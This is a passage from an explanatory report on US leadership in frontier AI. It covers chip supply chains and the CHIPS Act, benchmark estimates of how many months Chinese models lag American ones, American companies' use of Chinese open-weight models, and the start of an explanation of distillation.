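# The United States in frontier AI: its models, its dependence on allies for chips, the CHIPS Act and its supply of talent

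## What counts as a lead in AI, and how AI chips are made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at a given time. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest frontier models, and American companies also design most of the chips that run them. Most of the manufacturing takes place in Taiwan, with memory from South Korea, machines from the Netherlands, optics from Germany and materials from Japan. Many of the industry's researchers and engineers also come from abroad. Since 2022 the US government has subsidised domestic chip plants under the CHIPS Act to reduce its dependence on foreign production.

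### Four meanings of "ahead"

People who say a country is ahead in AI often mean it has the best model. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between one country's model reaching a level of performance and another country's model matching it. Rivals can shorten the lag through their own research or through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. They can also build on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

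Others measure a lead by compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. The result depends on whether they count the owners of compute or its users. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve its Claude models. A country can also have a lot of compute without using it for frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (May 2026) estimates that most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside the frontier labs.

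A country can also control the inputs to compute, such as chip designs, factories, machines and materials. Taiwan and the Netherlands have no frontier models, yet a halt in supplies from either would hold back every American developer. Finally, a country can have the people who build the models, chips and machines, though they can move to another employer or country.

A single release can change which AI model ranks first. A new chip plant, however, can take more than five years to bring into production, according to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024). The United States can therefore have the best model today while relying on factories that it does not control and could not quickly replace.

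### Why frontier models need so many chips

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts step by step. The training text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter: two to compute a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. Total training compute is therefore roughly

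C ≈ 6 × N × T,

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies this convention to models in which every parameter is active for every token. By this rule a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, and the compute behind frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. An AI accelerator is a chip built for calculations of this kind. One widely used accelerator, Nvidia's H100, performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed one H100 would need about 8,000 years for the Grok 4 run, and 100,000 of them about a month. Real runs take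 longer, because chips do not sustain their peak speed and much training uses 16-bit numbers, which halve it.

Running a finished model takes less computation per token than training it, about two operations per parameter, but the computation recurs with every request. OpenAI serves around one billion users. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the company had access to computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s (range 1.25 to 2.2 million), and that over the year it split its compute about evenly between serving users and research. These two uses compete for processors. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from that year, reports an Epoch AI researcher's view that one training run of 10²⁷ operations would probably have tied up half of them for three months. Data centres have since grown much larger. In December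 2025, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, 23 times a month.

### From design to server

Making a chip takes four to six months and more than 500 stages, and no country can perform all of them for every type of chip, according to *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2023), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), groups the stages into design, manufacture, and a last phase of assembly, testing and packaging.

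**Design.** Engineers decide what the chip must do, plan its architecture and test the plan by simulation. They depend on electronic design automation software, whose leading suppliers are American. AI accelerators are logic chips, which process information, whereas memory chips store it. Design needs little physical capital but yields about half of the value added in the whole chain, according to the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry* (2023) estimates that the cost of designing and prototyping a chip rose from about $51 million for a manufacturing process that was advanced in 2011 to $542 million for one that was advanced in 2020.

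**Wafers and materials.** Suppliers grow an ingot, a cylinder of very pure silicon, and slice it into thin discs called wafers. Chip factories also use gases, acids, polishing compounds and photoresist, a coating that reacts to light. According to the OECD, some chips require up to 500 specialty chemicals.

**Lithography and fabrication.** A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, building each circuit in layers. Machines deposit a thin film, cover it with photoresist and project a pattern onto it with light. A chemical developer washes away part of the photoresist, and etching removes the uncovered film. The fab repeats this cycle many times until the wafer carries a grid of identical circuits, each called a die. The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work.

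Manufacturers label each generation of their process, or node, with a length such as 5 nm or 3 nm, although the Congressional Research Service notes that these labels no longer describe any physical dimension of the chip. A lower number means a newer process, and the newest is called the leading-edge node. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, published in December 2025, the accelerators in cloud data centres are made at the 3, 4 and 5 nm nodes. A fab working at these nodes needs lithography machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

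An accelerator has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them, so slow memory leaves it idle. Manufacturers therefore place stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside the processor. HBM and the processor come from different fabs, because plants for advanced logic and for memory are highly specialised. Of the 48 fabs in the OECD's database that can make advanced logic chips, 96% make nothing else. The OECD stresses that a fab built for power chips, for instance, cannot produce advanced logic or memory, so a government that wants more accelerators cannot simply convert an existing plant.

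**Packaging and testing.** Workers and machines cut the wafer into dies, test them and enclose the working ones in packages with electrical connections. For most chips this work is labour-intensive and earns low margins, so it is concentrated where wages are lower. AI accelerators need advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory dies into one closely connected unit. An AI company cannot use a processor die until it has gone through this step, wherever it was made.

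**Assembly into servers.** Manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards with power and networking components, then install the boards in racks. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) reports that one AI server rack holds more than 4,500 packaged chips, which make up over 95% of the rack's value. Many of these are ordinary chips made with older processes, and a shortage of them can also delay a server.

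### Why design and manufacture separated

Chip companies originally made the chips they designed, and some, such as Intel, still do. This became harder as plants grew more expensive, because a plant earns back its cost only if it runs close to full, and few designers sell enough chips to fill one. In 1987 the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) became the first foundry, a company that makes only other companies' designs. Foundries spread the cost of a plant across many customers, which lets new firms enter the market with design alone, as Accenture's *Semiconductor Value Chain Report* explains. Chip firms without factories, such as Nvidia, are called fabless. Google also designs accelerators and has other companies manufacture them.

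The split worked well for American designers. Companies headquartered in the United States took 53.4% of world chip sales in 2025, according to LaRocca, director of market research at the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body. But from the 1980s manufacturing shifted towards Japan and the rest of East Asia, with South Korea specialising in memory and Taiwan in foundry work. The US share of world fabrication capacity fell from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

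American debates on chips constantly cite this figure. It comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which favours public support for its members. An earlier version, which the association published with BCG, a consultancy, in 2020, gave 12% as the latest value. The figure is a share of world capacity, which rose by 81% between 2012 and 2022, so a country could add plants and still see its share fall. It counts capacity by the location of the fab, whoever owns it, so a Korean company's plant in Texas counts as American.

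More importantly, the 10% figure covers capacity of all kinds. Analysts measure capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers a fab can process in a month. The OECD notes that this ignores the type of chip, the size of the die and the yield, so a wafer of simple power chips counts the same as a wafer of AI accelerators. The 10% figure overstated the US share of leading-edge output. Varadarajan and colleagues found that in 2022 the United States made no logic chips on processes newer than 10 nm. OECD data for September 2025 rank the United States second in advanced logic, at 0.84 million wafers a month against Taiwan's 1.55 million, but the OECD sets the cutoff for advanced logic at 20 nm, which includes several generations too old for current accelerators.

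Any chip designer can place orders with a foundry, but a company that makes its own products may reserve its fabs for itself. More than half of American capacity belongs to fabs of the second kind, and in 2020 the United States had only 7% of the world's foundry capacity for logic chips. That share matters more than total American capacity to a company such as Nvidia, which designs chips but has no fabs.

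President Biden signed the CHIPS Act on 9 August 2022 to expand chip manufacturing in the United States. It provided $11 billion for research and $39 billion in incentives for chip plants and their suppliers. Most of the incentives are direct funding, which the Department of Commerce normally pays out as a project meets agreed milestones. The act also created an investment tax credit for part of the cost of building and equipping a plant, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the credit is open only to projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026.

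### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Tests that set two models the same tasks measure how far apart the models are on those tasks, but not which one people prefer to use. Records of downloads and traffic give some evidence of preference, though price and ease of access influence them as much as quality does. Counts of chips, data centres and spending indicate the resources a developer has. These counts are mostly estimates because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. The figures in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) therefore often start from electrical power or spending and have wide margins of error.

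Company filings and trade records show who supplies whom now, but not how quickly a customer could replace a supplier. Past shortages give some evidence of this. But no one has observed the loss of Taiwan's chip output, and the reliability of simulations depends on their assumptions.

It is easy to confuse what a subsidized company did with what the subsidy caused. An audit such as GAO's compares contracts, milestones and payments, and can establish whether a project is on schedule. To judge whether the company would have built the plant anyway, economists need a comparison with firms or places that the law did not affect. It is also uncertain when the law's effects began. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, which found that chip companies began hiring in expectation of subsidies in June 2021, fourteen months before the CHIPS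 Act became law.

The same difficulty arises with talent. Career data show where researchers studied and where they work now, but not why they left or stayed. Studies of visa rules come closer to explaining this when they compare similar cases separated by chance, such as employers that won or lost a lottery for the H-1B, the main US temporary visa for skilled workers.

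## Tests that compare American and Chinese models

In tests published in 2026, the best Chinese models performed about as well as American models that were four to eight months older. These estimates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as science questions, bugs in computer code or simulated network break-ins. Newspapers often report a much smaller gap, of 6% or 3%, but the same test results can produce both kinds of figure, depending on how analysts convert them.

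### How CAISI reduces many tests to one score

The most detailed official comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce. CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which grades students and exam questions together. Each AI model takes the place of a student, and each benchmark task takes the place of an exam question. CAISI assumes that a model solves a task with probability

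p = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI searches for the values that best fit the results of all the models on all the tasks.

Abilities are easiest to compare through odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Under this formula, the odds are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which therefore depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in odds.

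In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gave it 800 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The difference of 460 points gives

10^(460/400) ≈ 14,

so on any given task DeepSeek V4 Pro has odds about 14 times lower. It would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time it would succeed 39% of the time, and on tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, 88%. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio probably lies between 11 and 18.

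The nine benchmarks in the comparison gave very different gaps:

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
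| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

GPT-5.5 solved every problem on OTIS-AIME 2025, so its odds there cannot be calculated. None of the other rows shows a 14-fold difference in odds. On PortBench, for example, the scores of 78% and 44% give odds that differ by a factor of only 4.5. The factor of 14 applies to a single task, while a benchmark average also includes tasks that both models almost always solve and tasks that neither can solve, which make the two models look more alike.

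The mathematics tests are saturated, meaning that all the leading models score close to 100%. Under item response theory, the information that a task yields about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of solving the task. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and only 0.03 when p is 97%. CAISI gives mathematics the same weight as each of the other four subject areas, but the mathematics results do little to show which of two strong models is better.

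A single ability score is also a simplification. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, but scored 199 points lower overall because it did much worse at hacking, rewriting programs and solving abstract puzzles. Weighting the five subjects differently would have changed the gap.

### From points to months

CAISI expresses the gap as a capability lag by plotting scores against release dates and fitting a straight line for each country. It includes only frontier models, which its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines as models more capable than any earlier one from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which was about eight months in May 2026. Comparing individual models gives the same lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in late April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous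 August.

DeepSeek's technical report implies a lag of only two months, because V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected. The choice of tests therefore changed the estimated lag by six months. A developer can leave out tests on which its model did badly, and can train the model on tasks that resemble the public ones. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results, and they included PortBench, its own unpublished test, and a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation probably does not explain V4 Pro's low scores on other tests.

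Secret tests prevent models from training on the answers, but outsiders cannot check whether the tasks happen to suit American models. This matters because CAISI, which runs the tests, is part of the US government, and part of its work is to help advance American leadership in AI. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025, the Secretary of Commerce announced that "American AI dominates".

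### A British check on CAISI's results

GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, came closer to the frontier. CAISI judged it similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its results varied by subject much as DeepSeek's did. It scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but 42% on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had described its coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

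The GLM-5.2 assessment does not list ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning, which was one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest areas. These two reports therefore do not show that the lag shrank from eight months to six between May and July.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same two Chinese models on its own cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, and simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, the same match that CAISI had found. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. On the simulated attacks, which take many steps, GLM-5.2 only reached the level of Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most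 of 2025, so the gap in cyber has narrowed. It warned, though, that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together, so their agreement only partly counters the charge of bias. Some Chinese experts describe a similar gap. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, considers Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). CAISI had found the same pattern in November 2025 when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on SMT 2025, but solved only 40% of the tasks on Cybench, a hacking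 benchmark, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

Both institutes also limit how many tokens a model may use. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens for each PortBench or hacking task and 500,000 for each SWE-Bench Verified task. The weighted total counts each output token in full and each input token as a small fraction of one. A model that reasons at length can run out of tokens before it finishes, and CAISI says its limits may be one reason its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'. The limits do not seem to explain the Chinese models' lag. When UK AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, on a larger set of tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same American models as before.

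The same token budget, however, costs much less with some models than with others. At the developers' list prices, an attempt of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Where correct answers are easy to recognise, repeated attempts could make up for some of its lower success rate.

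### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and many commentators took it as a sign that China had caught up. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. Moonshot had not yet published the model's weights, and the way it hosted the model meant the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests.

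In ExploitBench, a model tries to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, whereas the strongest models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

In the other main test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so these figures would be lower against a well-protected company.

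The institutes did not say how many months behind Kimi K3 was. They estimated its overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone, so the score had a wider margin of error than those of other models. The tests are good evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind in hacking, but they don't show how far behind it was in mathematics, writing or ordinary programming.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index also uses item response theory, but estimates both how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

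By this index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI calculates China's lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model so far and finding the last date on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. In data through the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

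Epoch AI assigns each model to the country of its developer, but that country is not always clear. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, and some of Epoch AI's data list it as both American and British. This hardly affects the lag, because only two Google models have led the index since September 2024, and each lost the lead within a month. A model labeled Chinese may also have been developed partly by distillation from American models.

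Epoch AI has since published scores as of 1 September 2026. The table below uses them to show how far five Chinese models lagged behind American frontier models. Each lag runs from the release dates of the American models that scored just above and just below the Chinese model.

| Chinese model | Release in 2026 | Score | American frontier models on either side | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
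| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0–6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 8.5–10.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 19 May | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2–6.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9–8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |

Epoch AI, which is independent of the US government, agrees with CAISI that DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to GPT-5. But it ranks Kimi K2.6, which came out four days earlier, slightly higher. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag therefore applies to the best Chinese model it had tested, and the best one available may have been only five or six months behind.

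The scores are too imprecise to settle how the models rank. Each has a margin of error of roughly two points either way. American frontier scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so two points equal nearly two months of progress.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows until the next strong Chinese release. Under Epoch AI's rule, it was 4.4 months on the day Kimi K3 came out. It had grown to almost six months by 1 September, because no later Chinese model on the list had beaten Kimi K3.

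Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. This is close to a comparison of the two countries, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that the best open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so an index that relies on public ones probably understates the gap.

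### Why a gap of 3% can also be a gap of months

Press reports usually give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. According to China Daily, Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, found an average gap of 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026. The figure was 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews. By early October it was about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

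A percentage gap between two scores depends on where the scale starts, so a 3% gap does not mean that one model can do 97% of what the other can. On the Epoch index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the leading model on 1 September, scores 162.5. Kimi K3, at 157.3, is 3% lower and four to five months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 6% below GPT-5.5 on the Epoch index and 37% below it on CAISI's scale. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, that 37% gap would fall to 20%, but each model's odds of solving any task would stay the same.

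The percentage of tasks solved has a natural zero, but it also has a ceiling. As models' scores approach that ceiling, the gap between them shrinks, even if the stronger model keeps its full lead on harder tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of two percentage points on the three mathematics tests and 35 on the hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tests.

Measuring the gap in months also has a weakness, because the result depends on how fast models are improving. At 14 points a year, the five-point gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 equals a lag of a little over four months. Before reasoning models appeared in late 2024, the frontier rose by about six points a year, and the same gap would have equaled a lag of ten months. When models are improving quickly, a short lag can therefore correspond to a large difference in ability. For a company choosing a model today, the success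 rate on its own kind of task is more useful than the gap in either months or points.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), places Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch index. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which many developers train for. Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks also favoured Kimi K3, since 24 of them tested vision or agent tasks and none tested cyber skills. Kimi K3 still beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35.

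Leaderboard positions can change within weeks. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

### Unreleased models and the gap in late 2026

All these lags are based on public release dates, which can be months after a developer had a working model. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. It scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. An index that leaves out such models will understate the American lead. scaling01 also suggests that American companies spend longer on safety tests before a release, which could add about a month to their true lead. Chinese companies may also hold models back, so outsiders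 cannot tell how large the error is.

Another way to measure the lag is to forecast how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. This forward-looking lag tends to be longer than the backward-looking one. From the trend on the Epoch index, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range from late December 2026 to June 2027. The forecast assumes that Chinese progress will continue at its recent pace.

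Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones differed widely in the last quarter of 2026. In October Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, put the gap at two to three months, according to China Daily. He added that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough, longer than any lag Epoch AI has recorded. In late November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months. Zhang's estimate of the current gap and Ahmed's forecast are both less reliable than a lag calculated from test scores.

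Epoch AI's most recent scores do not include the strongest American models of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4). They also leave out GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Z.ai and DeepSeek released in August and September. The lag of almost six months on 1 September is therefore the latest figure based on a broad set of tests, and releases on both sides may have changed it since.

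A measured lag also cannot show what would happen if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that this question matters more to governments than the present gap. The answer depends on how much of China's progress is its own and how much comes from American models and chips.

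## Who uses Chinese models, and how much they copy American ones

American companies run Chinese models in everyday products, even though the best Chinese models trail the American frontier by several months. Nobody knows how many companies use them, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without telling the developer. American officials accuse Chinese developers of building these models partly by distilling American ones.

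### What the House committees found

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees of the House of Representatives published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had opened the investigation in April, according to the accompanying announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They examined three companies: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

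Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how three American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. They include an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship coding model, on a base model from Moonshot AI. DoorDash reported "non-trivial" use of 25 Chinese model families, by which it meant at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs.

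Most of this use does not appear in sales records. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, and Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States. A company can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. The House Homeland Security Committee considers these derivatives far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. The origin of Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer identified its base model.

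By the committees' broadest figure, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. The repository serves the whole world, so the figure does not measure American use. Downloads also do not show how much a model is used, since an engineer may try one once and delete it, while a single copy at Airbnb can answer thousands of customers.

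The committee report also argues for 12 policy recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The chairmen had favoured closer scrutiny of Chinese models and support for American alternatives since at least July, when they wrote to DoorDash (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). The companies' disclosures about their own systems are therefore better evidence than the chairmen's interpretation of them.

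The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison only partly fits DoorDash, which estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

### Many tokens, little money

Other sources count tokens or spending. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to models from dozens of companies, publishes its traffic in *State of AI 2026* (2026), and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* breaks that traffic down by country. The investment firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers in September for *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. The detailed survey figures come from a Chinese newspaper's account, 岳's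 *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026). Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) uses payment records from customers of the finance company Ramp.

| Measure | Date (2026) | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Week to 22 November | 53% Chinese | Yicai Global |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Week of 23 November | 78% open-weight | OpenRouter |
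| Spending on OpenRouter | November | Just over 25% open-weight | OpenRouter |
| Tokens used by American enterprises | September | 19% open-weight | 岳 |
| American enterprises' spending on models | September | 4% open-weight | 岳 |
| AI-buying businesses that pay for platforms serving open models | July | 6.1% | Fortune |

OpenRouter's figures are high partly because its customers are spread around the world and its data exclude companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Token counts also give great weight to agents, which repeatedly send the same instructions and files to a model. In October the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person.

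In Menlo's survey, Chinese models accounted for 89% of American enterprises' spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone accounted for 61%. Headlines repeated the 89%, but open models made up only 4% of all model spending, so Chinese models made up about 3.6%. Some of that money probably went to American cloud companies that host the models.

Price explains the difference between tokens and money. Menlo put the average price of a million tokens at $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. If open models supply 19% of the tokens, their share of spending should be

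(0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%,

which matches the survey. Over the year to September, open models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and so has an interest in the success of closed models, but OpenRouter's data show the same pattern.

### What a Chinese model costs to run

A company can save a lot of money by leaving a frontier model. Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees, was spending more on Anthropic's Claude than on its payroll. In June 2026 it switched to DeepSeek V4 and reported a 95% fall in running costs, according to *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half, even though it was using more tokens.

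Part of such a saving comes from accepting a weaker model, and American companies sell cheap, weaker models too. CAISI therefore compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, by measuring the full cost of tasks that both models solved on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

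The list prices per million tokens help to explain this range:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Cached input is text that the provider has already processed and can reuse. Suppose an agent reads a million tokens and writes 20,000. If all the input is new, the task costs $1.81 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.84 with GPT-5.4 mini. If 99% of the input is cached, it costs $0.10 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.17 with GPT-5.4 mini. Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task, so a buyer can't tell from the price list which will be cheaper.

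Not all Chinese models are cheap. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for Kimi K3, more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models cost.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a prompt x to a stronger model, often called the teacher, and records its answer y. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the same answer. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

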